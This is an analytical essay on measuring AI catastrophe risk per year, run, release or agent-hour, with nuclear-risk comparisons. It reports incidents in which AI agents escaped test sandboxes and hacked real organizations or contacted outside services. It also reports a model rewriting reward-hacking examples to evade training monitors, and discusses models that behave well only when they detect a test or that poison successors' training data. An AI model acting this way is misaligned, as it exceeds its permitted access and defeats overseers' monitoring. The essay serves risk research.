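The result is a rate of expected damage in dollars a year, not a yearly chance of catastrophe. Sixty attacks a year that each cost $500,000 produce an expected $30 million in damage. A 1% yearly chance of a single $3 billion attack produces the same figure, but only this second case resembles the nuclear problem. The factors can also change together, because a profitable method attracts more attackers and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences.

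Cyberattacks suit this method because they happen often enough to count. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Reactor methods depend on engineers identifying in advance most of the ways a system could fail, which is much harder for AI that can perform many different tasks in open-ended settings. One adaptation in the paper sorts risks into broad bands, partly because there is no long record of failures for calculating exact probabilities.

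### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers sometimes have to price events without precedent. An American terrorism insurance programme, for example, asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. They would repeat the process regularly so that they missed fewer possible disasters.

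In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process and each causes a random loss Z. If N catastrophes happen in t years, the total loss is

Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

This is the constant-hazard model, in which catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, so the output is a rate, along with a range of possible losses. Carpenter and colleagues also consider risks that emerge or change over time, which suits AI better. They propose a method, but underwriters would still have to supply the numbers by judgement. The method would also miss any scenario that nobody had thought of, just as Hellman's Cuban calculation left out every other route to war.

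### Risk that builds up over attempts

AI agents carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, so risk can accumulate within hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed.

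Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula for this. On each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely, or "escape" by having an effect outside its permitted limits. Otherwise, it tries again. If e is the chance of escape on each attempt and h is the chance that the attempt ends the run in any of these ways, the chance of escape within K attempts is

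(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt and a 9% chance of finishing or stopping safely. Its cumulative chance of escaping levels off at 10% as attempts increase. If it could never finish or stop, that chance would be 63% after 100 attempts and would approach 100%. An agent that stops trying can therefore be much safer than one that doesn't, even if both are equally likely to escape on any one attempt.

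The limit applies only to a single run. If twenty runs each have a 10% chance of an escape and are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 88%, though runs of the same model may not be independent. The formula gives a probability per run, so calculating a yearly risk also requires the number of runs in a year.

Bouke searched 102 published safety evaluations for the data needed to estimate all the parts of this model, and none reported enough. Only 23 distinguished attempts that a safeguard blocked from attempts that succeeded. American false-alarm records from the Cold War were better in this respect, because they showed how many alarms reached each stage.

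### The incidents of 2026

AI has also had close calls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its competitor Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

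As with Cold War incidents, it is hard to say how worrying these were. Anthropic first described them as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, and took some comfort that one model had stopped its attack after realizing the target was real. In a September follow-up, Anthropic revised this view and concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

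In the follow-up, researchers also restarted the model that had stopped from different points in the same incident, to test whether its stopping had been luck. Most of the time it continued the attack. Nobody could rerun Stanislav Petrov's 1983 decision this way, so it remains a single case. In a reconstruction based on another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Analysts of nuclear war have never had such direct evidence of how often a dangerous situation leads to a harmful decision. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

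### What an incident rate would mean

Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on what the incidents are divided by. The July search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The wider search, reported in September, found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

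| Search | Incidents | Rate per incident | Runs involved | Rate per run involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 3 | 1 in 47,000 test runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 test runs |
| September | 4 | 1 in 120 million transcripts | 7 | 1 in 69 million transcripts |

Claude looked thousands of times safer in September than in July only because the second search added a huge number of transcripts in which an attack on a real company was much less likely.

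Changes in reporting are just as misleading. The number of reported incidents in a year is roughly

number of runs × chance of an incident per run × share discovered × share disclosed

Bouke lists 22 publicly documented incidents, four in 2025 and 18 in the first nine months of 2026. That is a sixfold increase in the yearly rate. The true rate could have risen sixfold, or it could have stayed the same while the share of incidents that became public rose from 10% to 60%. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, so at least some of the increase probably comes from companies looking harder. Recent months may also be undercounted, since one developer took 54 days to detect an incident and another 44 days to disclose it.

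The incident rate also depends on which tasks a company tests. Using OpenAI's figures for the Hugging Face incident, Bouke calculates that test tasks no model had ever solved were 47 times as likely as the others to come up on a message board the agents improvised. A company could therefore reduce its incident rate by removing those tasks from its tests, without making its models any safer in other settings.

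Companies also change their systems after an incident, so a rate calculated from past incidents may describe conditions that no longer exist. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for risky work and much wider monitoring. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This is modest evidence against the philosophers' prediction that developers will always keep going, but the prediction covers thousands of years, and most of the paused training resumed after two weeks.

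The yearly risk of catastrophe depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each becomes a catastrophe. At 24 incidents a year, a one in 100,000 chance per incident gives a yearly risk of 0.02%, while a one in 1,000 chance gives 2.4%. Rerunning the models can show how often they would attack a company, but not how often such an attack would end in a global disaster. For the 2026 incidents, the chance of disaster may have been practically zero, because the models were pursuing narrow test exercises. It could be higher for more capable models with broader goals, even if they caused fewer incidents.

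## Whether successive AI deployments are like repeated nuclear crises

Risk can compound over releases of new AI models, as it does over years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of human extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. A company that accepts 2% for one model would presumably accept it again for the next, and so would its competitors. He writes that after "a few dozen releases" humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2% per release, that point comes at the 35th release.

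This calculation treats releases as independent trials with the same odds, just as a constant-hazard model treats years. Nuclear crises don't fit that description very well, and AI deployments fit it worse.

| Feature | Nuclear crises | AI deployments |
|---|---|---|
| What the trials share | Governments, weapons and warning systems | Training methods, data and sometimes the model itself |
| Change from one to the next | Much the same weapons, and leaders who fear the same outcome | Models with new abilities |
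| Testing beforehand | Only drills and war games | Tests of each model before release |
| How a trial ends | Visibly, usually within weeks | Gradually, after the next has begun |
| Failures | Nobody could miss a full-scale war | A fault can stay hidden for months |

### How one flaw can recur

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too. In 1983, a different Soviet officer might have judged the false alarm differently from Petrov, but a thousand copies of one model would mostly have made the same decision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that this undermines redundancy, because a group of agents built on one model can all fail at once.

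Successive models from one company differ, but they share training methods, including any mistakes in them. Developers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), for signs of bad intentions. They try not to reward or punish the model for what it writes there, since that could teach it to hide those signs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed this reasoning to the software that assigns rewards in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a separate mistake had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and argues that Anthropic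 should have changed its procedures then.

Training data can also carry traits from one model to another. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. As the paper's title indicates, the effect may be specific to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights, so it may not apply to how companies train their main models.

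Models from different companies fail less independently than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

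Some of this agreement occurs because certain wrong answers are tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that in a study of 38 models. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Models' errors are therefore related but far from identical. These studies mostly measure wrong answers on tests, and nobody knows whether dangerous actions would be as closely related.

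A shared cause can also lie outside the models. Over seven weeks in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google separately disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that all the breaches came from tests by the same supplier, Irregular, which considers them a single issue. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers gave an imaginary target a name that matched a real website and unintentionally left the models with internet access. Counting the four announcements as independent failures would overstate the evidence that AI companies were losing control of their models.

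Nuclear crises can share causes of danger too, such as poor communications and unreliable warning systems. But the people and disputes changed from one crisis to the next, so a mistake in one was less likely to recur in another.

### Twenty deployments at 1% each

Suppose there are 20 deployments, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

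1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%

Now suppose the risk comes from a possible flaw in the methods behind all 20. There is a one in ten chance that the flaw exists. If it does, each deployment has a 10% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, none of them can fail. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%), but the chance of at least one failure is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 8.8%

At the extreme, all 20 deployments stand or fall together, and the chance of any failure is only 1%.

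| How the deployments are linked | At least one failure in 20 | At least one failure in 100 | Average number of failures in 20, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.2% | 63.4% | 1.1 |
| Possible shared flaw | 8.8% | 10.0% | 2.3 |
| Stand or fall together | 1.0% | 1.0% | 20 |

Dependence between deployments lowers the chance of at least one failure because it concentrates failures in fewer possible worlds. In 1,000 worlds with 20 deployments each and a 1% chance of failure per deployment, there will be about 200 failures in total, however the deployments are linked. If the deployments are independent, about 182 worlds will have at least one failure. With a possible shared flaw, about 88 will, and if all the deployments in a world succeed or fail together, only about ten will. As the number of affected worlds falls, each has more failures on average.

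If a single failure would end civilization, only the first one matters, and dependence between releases makes survival more likely. Suppose Häggström's 2% per release came from a one in five chance of a shared flaw that gave each release a 10% risk. The total risk could then never exceed 20%, however many releases there were, whereas with independent releases it would approach 100%.

The real pattern is probably in between, because developers fix some flaws and introduce others. Suppose the 20 deployments belong to four families of five, and each family has its own one in ten chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one failure is then 15%, close to the independent case. If developers kept producing new families forever with the same odds, failure would eventually be certain, as in Hellman's argument.

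Clustered failures are worse than separate ones when people could survive any single failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can disrupt all of them at once. A bank can turn to other banks for help if its own system fails, but not if theirs have failed for the same reason.

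Dependence between failures also raises the risk when AI models are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. A mistake gets past a pair of monitors only if both fail, and dependence makes that more likely. Common-cause failures are a problem for a reactor's safety systems for the same reason. Dependence lowers the risk across a series of deployments, however, because there a single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

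Some evidence suggests that this problem affects AI monitors. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions had substantial common failures. If AI also reviews and tests such programs, it may overlook the flaws that the AI programmer introduced.

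These comparisons all assume a 1% risk per deployment. If companies rely on the same methods, that risk might be higher, because nobody is trying alternatives that could turn out to be safer. The lower total is therefore no reason to want all models to be alike.

### New abilities and tests before release

The stakes in a nuclear crisis have changed little since the 1960s, because American and Russian leaders still control much the same weapons and fear the same war. AI models change much faster, so a series of safe releases is weaker evidence that the next release will be safe.

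Anthropic's "continuity argument" is that a new model probably won't have dangerous goals if it is built in a similar way to past models, none of which showed signs of pursuing such goals in use. But the company gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the increase in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but rated the overall risk, though very low, as higher than for earlier models. A model that is less inclined to cause harm can still be more dangerous if it is more capable and works with less supervision.

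Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% for the first release and grows by a quarter with each later release. The first ten releases carry a combined risk of 3.3%, so they will probably all be safe. The next ten carry a combined risk of 27%. The risk per release could instead fall if safety methods improved faster than the models' abilities.

Developers can test a model before releasing it, whereas governments can't try out a nuclear crisis in advance. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and tests would catch the flaw 90% of the time. A model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being flawed. If the tests would catch the flaw only half the time, that chance is 5.3%.

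Häggström doubts that tests can provide much assurance about the most capable models. No finite number of tests can cover every situation that a model will meet in use, and a model that recognizes a test could deliberately behave well until its release.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to both concerns. Early versions of Mythos Preview showed their most worrying behaviour when employees used them for complex work, not in the company's standard tests. Anthropic also tested its training monitors on known ways for a model to cheat on its tasks, and they caught about 90%. Researchers then let Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitors had caught, giving it up to ten rounds of attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. After this, about 40% of the cheats no longer counted as severe. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh, but it suggests that a monitor's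 success rate against accidental faults could be a poor guide to its success against deliberate concealment.

In some ways, an AI release resembles the first nuclear test more than a nuclear crisis. Before the Trinity test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and considered this very unlikely, though they wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Häggström compares their report to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risk needed more research. Both the test and the release went ahead. Trinity settled a question about physics, so anyone who exploded a similar bomb afterwards could be confident that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. The safe release of GPT-4 was much weaker evidence that its more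 capable successors would also be safe.

### Deployments that overlap and faults that stay hidden

The Cuban missile crisis had a clear, public end, though some of its dangers stayed secret for decades. An AI deployment has no such clear end, because people may use a model for months or years, and the company usually releases a new model before retiring the old one.

Irregular's tests show how easy it is to miss a fault. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of the hacking that the models were supposed to do. Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular notified the AI companies in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents publicly in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set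 misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites until researchers published evidence of it.

A quiet period is less informative if a flaw could have stayed hidden. Suppose there is again a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If such a flaw had a 90% chance of showing up within a year, a quiet year would lower the probability that the model has one to 1.1%. If it had only a 10% chance of showing up, a quiet year would lower that probability only to 9.1%. This problem doesn't arise with nuclear war, because we can be sure whether one happened.

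Companies can look for faults after release. OpenAI has AI models search past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, to see whether something ChatGPT did might explain it. This is a sensible way to find behaviour that upsets people, but it is less likely to find faults that leave the user satisfied, such as a hidden weakness in code. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid doing anything noticeable for many months after release, but considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6.

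Overlap also means that a faulty model could help build its successors. Anthropic's employees use Mythos Preview for research and model training, and the company assesses the risk that a model might poison the training data of future models or plant weaknesses in code to help those models. If a model did either unnoticed, its deployment would seem successful but make later ones more dangerous. A nuclear crisis can't secretly alter the weapons, though one that ends peacefully can still make the next one worse by convincing leaders that the other side always backs down.

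AI might also cause a catastrophe without any single deployment failing badly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden, decisive disaster with one that builds up gradually. The formula for the chance of at least one failure doesn't apply to a gradual disaster, because that depends on how smaller harms combine.

### One dangerous passage or many

Some people think most AI risk comes from a single dangerous period. On this view, if the first extremely powerful AI has acceptable goals, it will have good reason to keep them, so running it for another year adds little risk. Others reply that the danger returns whenever someone builds a more capable system or another company or country catches up, and that even an AI with good goals could make a mistake when designing its successor. This reply is convincing as long as several developers keep building new systems, but it would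 be much weaker if the first powerful systems could reliably make later ones safe.

Under either view, AI developers face some of the same pressures as governments in a nuclear crisis. Both may take risks for fear of losing to a competitor, and both may have to decide quickly. A president might have about three minutes to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run unreleased models through thousands of simulations. Safety can then depend on one person's judgement, such as a duty officer deciding whether to believe a warning of five missiles, or an engineer deciding whether a made-up company name is really unused. Since there has been neither a full-scale nuclear war nor an AI catastrophe, nobody can work out from past cases how often a crisis or an incident would lead to one.

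## What to count AI risk per

Häggström's 2% is a risk per release of an AI model, Bouke's formula gives a risk per run, and Cappelen and colleagues need a risk per year for their argument about oversight. The unit that risk is counted per, such as a release, a run or a year, is called an exposure unit. The choice of unit matters because the numbers of models, runs and hours of use can grow at very different rates. Two people who agree that the risk is 0.1% this year could disagree widely about next year if one thinks the danger comes from each new model and the other thinks it comes from each hour of use.

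### Units in other industries

Nuclear engineers measure risk per reactor-year, which suits a machine that runs steadily. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits apply to each plant, so someone living near two plants at the upper limit would face about twice the risk of someone living near one.

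Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Hours suit parts that can fail at any time, but takeoff and landing happen once per flight, however long it lasts. Suppose takeoff and landing together carry a 9 in 100 million chance of a crash, and each hour in the air adds 1 in 100 million. The chance of a crash is then 10 in 100 million for a one-hour flight and 19 in 100 million for a ten-hour flight. The short flight is about half as dangerous per flight but about five times as dangerous per hour.

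Rocket engineers usually measure risk per launch. The US space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights, about 1.5%, ended in disaster. At that rate, the risk of a disaster was about 13% in 1985, when there were nine flights, and zero in 1987, when there were none. An average yearly figure would not show this difference.

Analysts measure nuclear war risk both per year and per crisis. A per-crisis figure leaves out false alarms in calm periods, which accounted for about half the risk in Barrett and colleagues' main model. A per-year figure includes every cause, but it assigns 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same risk as any other year.

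### Changing the count but keeping the rate

Suppose each new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies release three models a year, the risk over ten years is

1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

If they release 30 a year, the same formula gives

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

The second figure is right only if all 300 models are as dangerous as the original 30 would have been. If companies are just releasing the same improvements in steps a tenth as large, the danger may not have changed at all. A proper conversion leaves the total unchanged. Ten small releases must together carry the risk of one large one, so the risk p of each small release has to satisfy

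(1 − p)^10 = 0.99

This gives a p of about 0.1%, and the ten-year total is still 26%.

In practice, smaller and more frequent releases might add some risk. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the original 1% come from the act of releasing a model, such as a mistake in its settings, and the other 0.8 come from its new abilities. Splitting each release into ten would divide only the second part, leaving a risk of 0.28% per release and 57% over ten years. To get the total right, an analyst has to give each cause its own unit and add them up:

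yearly hazard = sum over causes of (units per year × hazard per unit)

### Six candidates for AI

Calendar years suit dangers that depend more on politics than on any particular model, such as a war between governments racing to build powerful AI. They also allow comparisons with nuclear war. Forecasters have often estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by a certain year, but a yearly rate calculated from those estimates can quickly become outdated, because developers may train and use far more AI next year than this year.

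Counting risk per training run suits the danger that a model escapes or acquires harmful goals before release. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a training task used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes. Such reports give the number of incidents, but calculating a rate per run also requires the number of runs, which outsiders generally don't know. Runs also vary enormously in size, and because a company can pause one and continue it later, ten weeks of training could count as one run or ten.

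The risk that alignment methods stop working on more capable models is better counted per model generation. Benchmarks provide some data on how much models improve, but version numbers are a poor guide. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the new major version number. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ten points above Fable 5.1's September score. Part of that increase may come from revisions to the scores, since Astra's also rose by three points in the meantime. Even so, counting generations by name would probably have missed the larger of these two improvements.

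Deployments are a good unit for misuse risk, because the danger depends on who can use a model and with what safeguards. Companies announce most public releases, so these are easy to count. But a trial with 100 users and a release to 100 million people would each count as one deployment. Deployments of open-weight models are harder to count, because anyone can download and run them. Epoch's researchers used one such model, GLM 5.3, to break into six versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 per version. Its developer released it once, but nobody knows how many people have deployed it.

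Agent-hours are a good unit for accidents that can happen whenever an AI agent is working. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. It estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. At 40 hours a week per employee, that is about 290 billion to 1.5 trillion agent-hours a year.

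At that scale, AI agents that met the aviation standard for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour, would cause hundreds of catastrophes a year. Even at the low end of the projection, keeping the yearly risk to 0.01% would require a rate of about one in 3 quadrillion per agent-hour, which is too low for any test to confirm directly.

Agent-hours aren't equally dangerous, however. An agent that can change a company's source code could do far more damage than one that answers questions about train times. Agents can also work together, as when OpenAI used 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. An hour of such a project counts as 10,000 agent-hours, but the agents' failures aren't independent, because they share a task and can pass mistakes to one another.

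The smallest of the six units is a single action, such as deleting a database or sending an order to a laboratory. This unit suits harm that one irreversible step could cause, and companies have huge numbers of logged actions to study. But an attack on a power grid might take thousands of steps that each look harmless, and an analyst who estimated risk per action by judging each step separately would miss the danger.

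### When the number of agents grows

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimated the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents by combining chip sales with an index of how well different chips run AI models. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so using it to measure exposure would have underestimated the growth in potential agent-hours.

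If the risk comes from independent accidents, and agents use the same share of capacity as before, the yearly risk should rise almost in proportion to capacity. But if every copy of a model shares a design flaw, the total risk from that flaw can't exceed the chance that it exists, as with a flaw shared by successive releases. More use raises that risk only if the flaw needs a rare trigger.

The next table compares two versions of the same year, with the risk starting at 0.1% in each case.

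| Source of the risk | Original use | 4.6 times as much use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 0.1% | 0.46% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw, which has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe at the original level of use | 0.1% | 0.38% |
| Half accidents, half a shared flaw that is certain to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.1% chance of a shared flaw that is certain to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% |

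Capacity is also only an upper limit on use. Li and Bye think the supply of agents could exceed demand. Meanwhile, some kinds of use are growing much faster than total capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling about every month. At that pace, it would grow 4.6-fold in just over two months. These agents help build new AI models, so if that work is unusually risky, the danger could grow much faster than total capacity.

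### How companies and regulators choose

A risk threshold is a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies appeared to have none. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to depend on. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, then make decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities.

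Their unit of exposure is the decision, because they expect the risks to come largely from a small number of choices, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Decisions are more practical to count than years because a company can choose not to release a model. But a decision has no fixed duration. In one of their examples, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone uses it to acquire a biological weapon. This could mean 0.01% in total or 0.01% for each year the system stays in use, and over ten years the second is about ten times as large.

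OpenAI mostly judges risk model by model. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a smaller unit by requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

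The size of the harm needs a unit as well. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A hundred incidents that killed 40 people each would cause 4,000 deaths without any of them exceeding the 50-death threshold. OpenAI's wording is broad enough that it could still treat them as severe, but the threshold alone wouldn't require it to.

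In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, employees use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so safety depends more on the model's own alignment.

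This is better than treating a model's whole life as one exposure, because each stage has different dangers. But a model's use can grow many times over within a single stage. OpenAI does monitor models continuously, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations during training and after deployment as a common feature of companies' policies. A company could also require a new review whenever agent-hours doubled. OpenAI already records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk might no longer hold, and growth in use could be one of them.

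### Many decisions, each under its limit

Suppose ten companies each make four major decisions a year, and each decision carries the maximum permitted risk of 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 3.9% in a year and 33% in ten years, even though no company has exceeded the limit. Most decisions would probably carry less risk than the limit allows, and shared causes could lower the total further. But a limit on each decision doesn't cap the total risk unless the number of decisions is also limited.

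Most existing proposals leave this gap. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's risk estimates with a preset limit before certifying a deployment, so each deployment is still judged separately. The EU's AI Act goes a little further for systems it classes as high-risk. As Koessler and colleagues point out, it requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. This prevents many small hazards within a system from adding up unnoticed, but it doesn't add up the risks of separate systems from different companies.

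Measuring each new model against the models already available can also hide the total increase in risk. If each model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack, ten models in a row could add a full point. OpenAI avoids this in one of its biological and chemical risk tiers by measuring how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021 did. With this fixed baseline, the increase measured for the tenth model includes any increase from the previous nine.

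Under a cumulative limit, regulators would set a budget for the total risk over a period, and each training run or release would use up part of it. The total can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, so the limit would hold however the failures are linked. With a budget of 1% for ten years and 400 decisions, the average decision could carry a risk of 0.0025%. A company would gain nothing by splitting a release into ten smaller ones, because together they would use as much of the budget. A model already in use would keep using up the budget for as long as it ran.

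Radiation workers have limits of both kinds. The international standard allows them an effective dose of 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. Inspectors can measure a radiation dose with a badge, but they have no similar way to measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. If companies' estimates were ten times too low, a 1% budget would permit a risk of nearly 10%. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A shared budget would strengthen that incentive, because a company that reported less risk could release more models. Governments would also have to divide the budget among competing companies and countries.

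Like the yearly risk of nuclear war, the yearly budget would have to keep shrinking for the total risk over all time to stay within a fixed limit. A budget that started at 0.1% a year and shrank by a twentieth each year would add up to about 2%.

### A tiny probability for each input

Some researchers are trying to measure risk at a much smaller scale. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concerns failures so rare that testers may never see one. The quantity to estimate is

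P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Here x is an input, such as a description of an engineering project, and M(x) is the action the model suggests. C is a detector that gives 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. D is the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs the model might get and how often.

Ordinary testing can't measure very small values of this probability. A million random tests without a failure put a 95% upper limit of about 3 in a million on the failure rate. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion tests. Testers can look for dangerous inputs deliberately, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

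The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure instead. Suppose a catastrophic response requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in 100. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is

(1/100)^20 = 10^(−40)

Nobody would find such an input by random testing, but the calculation doesn't require finding one. The result depends heavily on the features activating independently, so common-cause failure is a problem here too, within a single model. If one input in a million activates all 20 features for the same reason, the true probability is at least one in a million.

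One of the proposed methods allows for some dependence. It starts with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculates the average and spread of the activations in the model's first layer, and how they vary together. It then approximates those activations with another bell-shaped distribution and repeats the process layer by layer up to the detector's output. The approximation can be inaccurate in the rare cases that matter. In experiments so far, methods of this kind have not outperformed importance sampling, in which researchers test suspicious inputs more often than they would normally occur and then correct for the oversampling. Researchers also don't yet know how to build a sufficiently reliable catastrophe detector.

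Even a rough estimate of the failure rate could help expose a model that behaves safely only when it detects a test. Such a model might pass every test it is given but still have a very small chance of misclassifying a test as a real opportunity to cause harm. Its estimated failure rate could then be far higher than that of a harmless model that passed the same tests.

Turning a probability per input into a yearly risk requires several more numbers. If the inputs are independent, the yearly rate is

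inputs per year × chance of a catastrophic response × chance that the response leads to a catastrophe

Suppose each input has a one in a trillion chance of producing a catastrophic response, and every such response leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then 0.1% with a billion inputs a year and 63% with a trillion.

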